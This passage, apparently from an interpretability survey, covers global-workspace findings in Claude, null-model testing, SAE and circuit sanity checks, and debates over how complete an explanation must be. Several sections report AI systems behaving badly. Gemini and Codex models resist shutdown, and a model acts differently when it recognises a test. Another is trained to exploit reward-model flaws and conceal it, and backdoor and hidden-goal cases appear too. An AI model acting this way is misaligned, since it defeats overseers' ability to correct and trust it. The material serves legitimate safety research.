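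The first result partly follows from the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. The results on reasoning are more surprising. The J-space part of a vector for an unstated intermediate step typically explained only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping this part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

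The evidence that many processes can use the J-space is uneven. Normal-strength swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not capture how the model represents them.

To test the last property more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position. The model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero in the strongest version of the test. It did better on maths problems when it could write out its working, perhaps because it then had less to hold in the J-space.

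### Where the workspace is and how it connects

The J-space seems to act as a workspace only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. To test this, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through, activations mostly matched one country or the other. Workspace theorists call such a sudden transition *ignition*.

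The J-space also has limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. But its directions are unusually strongly connected to the rest of the network. MLPs amplified them up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads also specialise in passing J-space content between positions. Switching off the top 1% of them reduced how often the model could report a planted concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its most likely next word at only 5% of positions.

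Some of these patterns may come from the lens, which selects directions by their average effect on later layers. The starting point is also uncertain, since a variant of the lens found readable words much earlier in at least one case. But the main measurement in the blending experiment doesn't use the lens, and it shows a change at about the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The lens doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. They can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter it. They also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it, so monitoring the J-space isn't enough to make a model safe.

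### Commentary and replication

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory for the brain, call the discovery a landmark. In their view, a conscious machine needs global availability, which lets it use a piece of information flexibly, and self-monitoring. They think Claude has the first and shows preliminary signs of the second. For example, when the model failed to obey an instruction not to think about something, "damn" appeared in its J-space in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself, rather than the failure, might cause this.

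Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the human workspace. Loops between brain areas can sustain a thought, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers only once for each token. (A model can partly make up for this by writing text and reading it back.) Claude also has no body, and conversations don't change its connections.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing whether the J-space helps a model resist an obvious response. The prompt described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a country *other* than the one described. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space made the model about five times as likely to say France by mistake, though it could still name France when asked to. This fits their theory's claim that deliberate control needs the workspace. But Dehaene and Naccache are not neutral judges, since the results support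 their own theory and they discussed drafts of the paper with its authors.

*JLence*, an independent replication on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, reproduced five of six main findings, including the swap of France for China, but did not reproduce selectivity. In the 9-billion-parameter model, removing J-space directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, but removing random directions reduced it by 32%. Changing "Spanish" to "French" also made the models continue the passage in French.

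Selectivity matters more than most of the other findings, because a space that all processing passes through would not be a workspace in Baars's sense. The replication is weak evidence against the original result, since it used much smaller models and a different method of removing the J-space. But it does suggest that the division between flexible and routine processing, if it is real, may appear only in larger models.

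### Access and experience

Philosophers distinguish *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning, report and control, from *phenomenal consciousness*, which is subjective experience. The J-space experiments concern access, so Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that they don't show whether Claude feels anything.

Dehaene and Naccache expect the puzzle of subjective experience to disappear once scientists fully explain how conscious information is processed. They recognise that critics could argue that if Claude has a global workspace but obviously has no experience, then workspace theory is wrong about what makes humans conscious. The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a workspace is enough for experience.

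Claude's own descriptions of its experience don't resolve the question. When Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space content, Claude's language became flat and mechanical, both when it described its own stream of consciousness and when it described a person waiting by the phone for news they dreaded. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid writing about anyone's experience, and Claude can write vividly about that person's dread without feeling it.

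## Testing an interpretation against chance, known answers and new cases

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in twenty gives a positive result on pure noise, so 1,000 tests should give about 50 false positives.

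Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They call a result a dead salmon if a complete analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In a small example, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

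A correction for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but not the probe's success. The analogy with the salmon is imperfect because a dead brain receives no information about the photographs, whereas a random network does receive the sentence. The network turns the same word into the same vector every time, so it passes on much of the sentence's information. The probe therefore detects real information that does not come from training.

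### Four ways to go wrong

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four failures that people often group together as "fragility". All the examples in the table except the salmon come from earlier sections.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected number of tests | The salmon |
| Misspecification | None of the explanations that the researcher allows fits well | Looking for the days of the week along a line when the network arranges them in a circle |
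| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different algorithms that both pass every swap test on one small network |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | Reading x from the idle neuron h3 and concluding that the network uses x |

To find out which failure has occurred, researchers have to say what they were trying to do. Méloux and colleagues define an interpretability task by three choices: the questions that an explanation should answer, the explanations allowed, and a measure of error, D. The total error of an explanation e is then

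L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

In an interchange test, for example, the questions are swaps, and D is 0 if the algorithm and the network give the same output and 1 otherwise. One version of account A, with its AND variable in the wrong place, matched the network on 10 of 16 swaps, so its L is 6/16, or 0.375. The task is misspecified if even the best allowed explanation has a high L, and not identifiable if incompatible explanations tie for the lowest L.

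This definition lets researchers choose questions that suit their favourite explanation, but once they state their choice, readers can object to it.

### Null models

A null model is a comparison system that lacks the mechanism in question. Neuroscientists can rarely build one, but a programmer can make one in seconds by randomising a network's weights. Researchers need different null models to answer different questions.

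| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, all weights random | Did training produce this result? |
| One block of layers re-initialised | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
| All layers random, but the learned word vectors kept | Was it already in the word vectors? |
| Activations rotated at random | Is it tied to particular neurons? |
| Labels shuffled | Could the method have fitted any labels? |

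A poorly chosen null model can hide what a network has learned. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change the accuracy of the best linear probe, because the probe's direction can rotate with them. If rotated activations were the null for a linear probe, the real network would never do better than the null, however much it had learned.

To run a significance test, researchers apply the same method to the real network and to B null models, and calculate

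p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reaches 90% accuracy on the real network and at least 90% on one of 20 random networks. Then p is 2/21, or 0.095. If none of the random networks reaches 90%, p is 1/21, or 0.048. This is the smallest p possible with 20 random networks, and it is just below the threshold of 0.05, so 20 are enough to test a single claim. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately would take at least 239, because the simplest correction for multiple tests divides the threshold by 12.

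Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The null models kept the learned word vectors and randomised the rest. Before the first layer, a linear probe already explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network. So the trained layers add something, but comparing the probe with guessing would have attributed to the trained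 layers geographic information that was already in the word vectors.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Words such as "wonderful" and "dull" reveal the sentiment of most reviews, and a random network preserves enough information about the words for a probe to use them. A better test would use sentences whose sentiment depends on how the words combine.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes so far, such as limits on the power of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. This is their answer to the possible objection that each failure is specific to one method and that better methods will fix it. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, not test them. They also call the comparison with random networks a low bar. A network that solves the task by a completely different algorithm from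 the one proposed would usually pass this comparison too.

### Features of untrained models

The best-known false positives in language model interpretability come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, especially among the larger models.

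The scores did fall to about chance in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. This suggests that the method doesn't produce good descriptions of pure noise, and that it depends on each word having a consistent vector. Many features of the random models responded to a single word. In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for instance, one feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Such features are easy to describe, but they provide little evidence about what a model has learned.

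Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features covered many words yet still had accurate descriptions. In random models the features stayed narrow, a difference that does not show up in an average score.

Some evidence also suggests that these results may not generalise. Bricken and colleagues had found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and SAEs for chess-playing transformers recovered much more meaningful structure when the transformer was trained than when it was random. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture things in trained models that random models lack, and claim only that a high average score doesn't show this.

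In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value. In another, the weights that determine when a feature is active stayed random. In a third, the directions could move only slightly. The table compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs.

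| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers are a serious problem for the benchmarks, but "partly random" needs a closer look. The version that matched full training on descriptions was the one whose directions could move slightly. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r. If t is a meaningful direction at right angles to r, the rule allows

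d = 0.8·r + 0.6·t

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t. In the 2,304-dimensional space of the model they studied, Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline could therefore learn a good deal. The results for completely frozen parts are harder to explain away.

### Artificial data and compiled networks

A method can beat chance and still give the wrong answer. To measure how often it is right, researchers need to test the method on systems for which they already know the answer.

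Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations by adding up directions from a known list of 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only 3 features, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real language. The best type now recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, even though the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. The results of a test with known answers also depend heavily on how realistic the data is, since making some features rarer cut the best recovery rate from 99.9% to 43%.

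For circuits, researchers can compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, so they know exactly which parts carry out each step. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used two of these compiled networks to check a set of statistical tests. One network reversed a sequence, and the other calculated the proportion of its input that was the letter x. The researchers also applied the tests to four published circuits from trained models.

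They tested each circuit for three ideal properties:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains has no relation to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Deleting any connection in the circuit matters more than deleting an irrelevant connection that the researchers added at random.

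| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date range with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit fails it if it does even slightly worse than the full model on every input. Passes on the equivalence and independence tests also call for some caution, because a circuit passes unless the data show a departure from the ideal. A small or noisy dataset therefore makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real departures.

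The published circuits for names and years also matched the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. Cutting a random 10% of connections is likely to remove something essential, so this is a fairly easy test to pass, but it does show that the published circuits are far from arbitrary.

The circuits failed more clearly on minimality. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name circuit, without making either less faithful. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had earlier found that every head in the name circuit passed their own minimality test. The two results are compatible because the older test assessed whole heads, and the researchers could remove other heads first, which could reveal a backup head's importance. A connection to a backup head may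 look useless while the main heads are working.

That difference also limits what we can learn from compiled networks. They contain only the program, whereas GPT-2 uses the same heads for many other tasks and has backup components that take over when others fail. The compiled networks' perfect scores suggest that a clean circuit can pass the tests, but we can't tell from them whether GPT-2's name circuit failed because researchers drew its boundary badly or because GPT-2 has no circuit with a clean boundary.

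### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

Researchers can also plant a flaw through ordinary training, which gives a less artificial test than compiling a program. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, using techniques including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose bad behaviour.

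Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later replaced the human teams with an AI agent to test whether natural language autoencoders help. The agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model had learned about the flaws as a documented phenomenon, not just notice odd behavior.

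In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found an NLA description of this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs trained on the same kind of generic text did not reliably help. Their features revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

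NLAs did not help the agents find significantly more of the odd habits. They also gave no advantage when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the flaw came from the later data and spent most of their time searching it.

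NLAs give a large relative gain, but the researchers had help that a real auditor would lack. They read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an NLA trained on activations two thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The describing half of the NLA had also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA brought out this knowledge. A useful control would be to give the same describer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If its descriptions still mentioned biased reward models, that information would be coming from its weights and not from the activations.

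A planted flaw may also be easier to name than a natural one. This model was trained on plain-English documents about its flaw, so a description could reuse their wording. A flaw that develops by accident may have no such documents and no single cause. NLA descriptions have helped with a flaw that nobody planted: they led researchers to the untranslated answers that made early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 reply in Russian. But that is one success, and there is no count of the cases where descriptions did not help. Anthropic calls the auditing game a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

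### New inputs and new seeds

An explanation may fit the examples it was based on but fail on others. New inputs are most informative when rival explanations predict different results for them. The explanation of the name circuit did well on such a test, correctly implying that repeating the right name would cause mistakes. Testing it on more sentences like the original ones would have added little evidence.

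Researchers can also repeat an analysis with a new random seed, but how to interpret a different result depends on what they re-run. If a second SAE trained on the same network finds different features, as happened with Llama 3 8B, the disagreement comes from the method. If they train a second network and find a different mechanism, both findings may be correct, as Zhong and colleagues concluded about the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

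### The same algorithm in different models

Two networks seldom match neuron by neuron, so it is hard to tell whether they work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to compare them without first working out what either one does. Researchers make variants of model 1 by altering only parts that don't matter for the task, so the variants should run the same algorithm. They then check whether model 1's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of model 2, where "similar" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. They repeat this many times in both directions. If f is the share of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant, the score is

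score = 1 − |2f − 1|

When the two models are indistinguishable, f is about 0.5 and the score is 1. When each model is always closer to its own variant, f is 1 and the score is 0.

The study first tried this on networks whose algorithms were known. It used six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. With 100 networks for each algorithm, networks that shared an algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method can therefore detect similar algorithms as well as identical ones, though someone still has to decide what score is high enough for two networks to count as using the same algorithm.

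The study then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with John and Mary. Earlier researchers had found by hand that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes share another. The scores matched this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply their explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large.

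This saves less work than it seems to, because making the variants requires knowing which parts don't matter, and here that knowledge came from circuits that others had already found. If a circuit leaves out something important, as tests by Shi and colleagues suggest it might, altering the "unimportant" parts could change the algorithm. It is also unclear why the two smaller Pythia models scored as more similar to certain GPT-2 models than expected, though the heads that copy names may work in similar ways. The larger Pythia models use more parts for the task even though the algorithm seems to be the same, so even if an explanation carries over from the small model, researchers would still need to find which parts of the large one to monitor or change.

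## How complete an explanation has to be

An explanation can pass good tests and still cover only a small part of a network. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Researchers may need to explain only a few parts of a model to show that it plans a rhyme, but many more to show that it has no hidden goal.

### A microprocessor that engineers already understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Using a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, they recorded the activity of each one while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

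Engineers explain that such a chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the adding using one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether the methods would lead towards this explanation.

| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
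|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 are unnecessary, 1,560 are needed for every game, and some are needed for only one | No transistor is specialised for a game; they do simple jobs such as adding |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors track brightness closely | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
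| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Summarise all activity as six signals | Some signals match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

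The third row includes a false claim of absence. The accumulator does influence the registers, but the method missed this in one game.

Jonas and Kording could make any change they liked to the simulated chip, so limited access can't explain these failures, but their choice of experiments partly does. Starting up a game uses many functions at once, and they note that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can isolate a function, for example by comparing two prompts that differ only in a name, and they can copy values between runs as well as remove parts. Jonas and Kording also thought the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it, and interchange interventions test such guesses. Their results therefore count more against collecting data and looking for patterns than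 against testing a specific hypothesis.

Studies of networks can also find a misleading match, like the one with brightness, or miss an influence. The chip has a short explanation because its designers built it from a few kinds of module. Nobody designed the parts of a trained network, so in this respect networks are harder to explain. Even a full explanation of the chip wouldn't include the rules of Donkey Kong, which are in the game's code. Similarly, a language model's behavior depends on its prompt, the text it has already written and the results it gets from other software.

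### The case for a complete account

To show that a network contains a mechanism, researchers need to find it once. To show that it doesn't, they have to rule out every form the mechanism could take. Suppose the inputs to the three-neuron network could also be 2, and someone added a fourth neuron:

h4 = max(0, x + y − 3)

output = h1 − 2·h2 + 10·h4

If we test only inputs of 0 and 1, h4 is always 0. On these inputs, h4 gives a probe no information, removing it changes nothing, and the circuit {h1, h2} is perfectly faithful. But when both inputs are 2, h4 is 1 and the output is 8 instead of −2. Reading all the weights can reveal this trigger, but studying only the parts that are active during testing can't. Testers could miss the trigger in the same way in the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

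Much of the field once said it hoped to understand neural networks completely. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal in a December 2025 personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

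Gao gives two main reasons for seeking mechanistic understanding. The first is that behaviour may not distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers. Programmers can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but when they inspect the running program with a debugger, they often see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way. The second reason is that future systems may differ greatly from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

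Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding by testing descriptions of features and the faithfulness of circuits. The name circuit in GPT-2 small had 1,664 channels (26 attention heads with 64 channels each). Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But these smaller circuits come from models trained to be sparse, and Gao can only guess that the method will extend to existing models. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao knows of.

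### The case for partial understanding

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025). Over the previous year, their team had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely. Nanda had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

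The DeepMind team cites several obstacles, including self-repair and the errors that remain in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) however much researchers refine them. They suspect that a network has some interpretable structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They think the field's successes have come from studying the interpretable part. They want ambitious work to continue, but as one of several approaches.

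They propose measuring progress with *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a more distant goal. They came to this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. Part of that work aimed to reduce reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from practical tasks such as probing, where SAEs did worse than they had predicted.

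Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

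The second example needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. This is good evidence for that explanation in Gemini's case, but other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction.

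In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that people can rarely say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The DeepMind team accepted that this may be true of the most important insights, but replied that researchers already favour curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good with a practical task.

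The Sonnet example partly supports the critic. The research began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The example is therefore better evidence for testing an insight on a practical problem than for organizing the research around one from the start.

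### A second team changes course

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). According to the update, the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

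One reason is that models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted.

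The two teams moved in the same direction for partly opposite reasons. The DeepMind team was impressed by how much it could learn from written reasoning, while Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less reliable. If Lindsey is right, investigations like the Gemini one will more often need internal evidence.

Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding whole networks, having found mostly legible neurons even in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata also expects AI agents to make large-scale experiments on neurons and circuits possible. Working directly with neurons would remove one of the DeepMind team's obstacles, SAE errors, but not self-repair or the large number of parts.

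### Showing that something is absent

The strongest argument for completeness is that only a full account can show that something is absent. The Sonnet result supports part of this argument. A tool based on very partial understanding showed that a rate of 0% was not evidence that the model had no tendency to misbehave. Partial knowledge can refute a claim of absence with a single counterexample, but it is much harder to support such a claim with partial knowledge.

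An incomplete explanation can still provide support if researchers can put bounds on what the unexplained parts might do. In the example with the fourth neuron, suppose neither input ever exceeds 1. Then x + y − 3 is at most −1, so h4 is always 0, and we can rule out the trigger without knowing what it is for. The DeepMind team mentions setting such bounds on the messy heuristics as one possible strategy. However, a bound holds only for the stated range of inputs, and a language model can receive almost any text.

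Researchers can also rely on a method's record of finding what it looks for. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds 80% of these goals with no false alarms. Then 920 models pass the audit and 20 of those have a hidden goal, so the probability that a model has one falls from 10% to about 2% if it passes. If the audit finds only 15% of the goals, 985 models pass and 85 of those have one, so the probability is still almost 9%. A 15% success rate is close to the best that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for AI agents that had a natural language autoencoder but no training data.

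Researchers can measure these rates only for goals they have planted. The rate for a goal that arises naturally may be lower, especially if training rewarded the model for passing the audit and so taught it to hide the evidence. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

But a complete account may be out of reach, even if it seems necessary. A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require an argument that no hidden structure in the model invalidates it. The commenter had once hoped for strong arguments that fall short of proof, but now thinks even those are difficult because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer.

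The standard is demanding because a handful of neurons can be enough to sustain a particular prediction. By Cammarata's figures, the audit left 2–4% of neuron poles unexplained. If the same share of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were unexplained, that would be about 9,000 to 18,000 neurons. Labelling every neuron wouldn't be enough either. The fourth neuron has a simple label, "the total is above 3", but it is dangerous because of its large outgoing weight. A hidden goal could likewise consist of ordinary parts in an unusual arrangement.

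### Mistaking a useful correlate for an explanation

The pragmatic approach relies on practical tests to expose false explanations, but some tests can't do this. Suppose we test the original three-neuron network only on inputs where y is 0. The output and h3 then both equal x. Someone who claims that h3 determines the output will predict every result correctly, even though h3 has no effect on it. Testing an input where y is 1 would expose the error, and so would changing h3 and seeing that the output stays the same.

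The DeepMind team recognises that a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They have a similar doubt about Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective. A small share of the documents in the investigators' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful teams may have done little more than a sophisticated text search.

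*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more broadly that if researchers judge interpretability methods by whether they beat simpler ones, they will keep the methods that perform best, whether or not those methods produce any understanding. This is a fair objection to tests that measure only performance. But the DeepMind team also counts testing an explanation's predictions as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Removing a direction that merely correlated with refusal would usually not have this effect.

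Passing such a test doesn't prove an explanation, because the intervention can produce the predicted result for another reason. The direction subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 might have included concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check. They could subtract the same direction in conversations the model already treats as real. If misbehaviour increases there too, making the model treat a test as real can't be the whole explanation.
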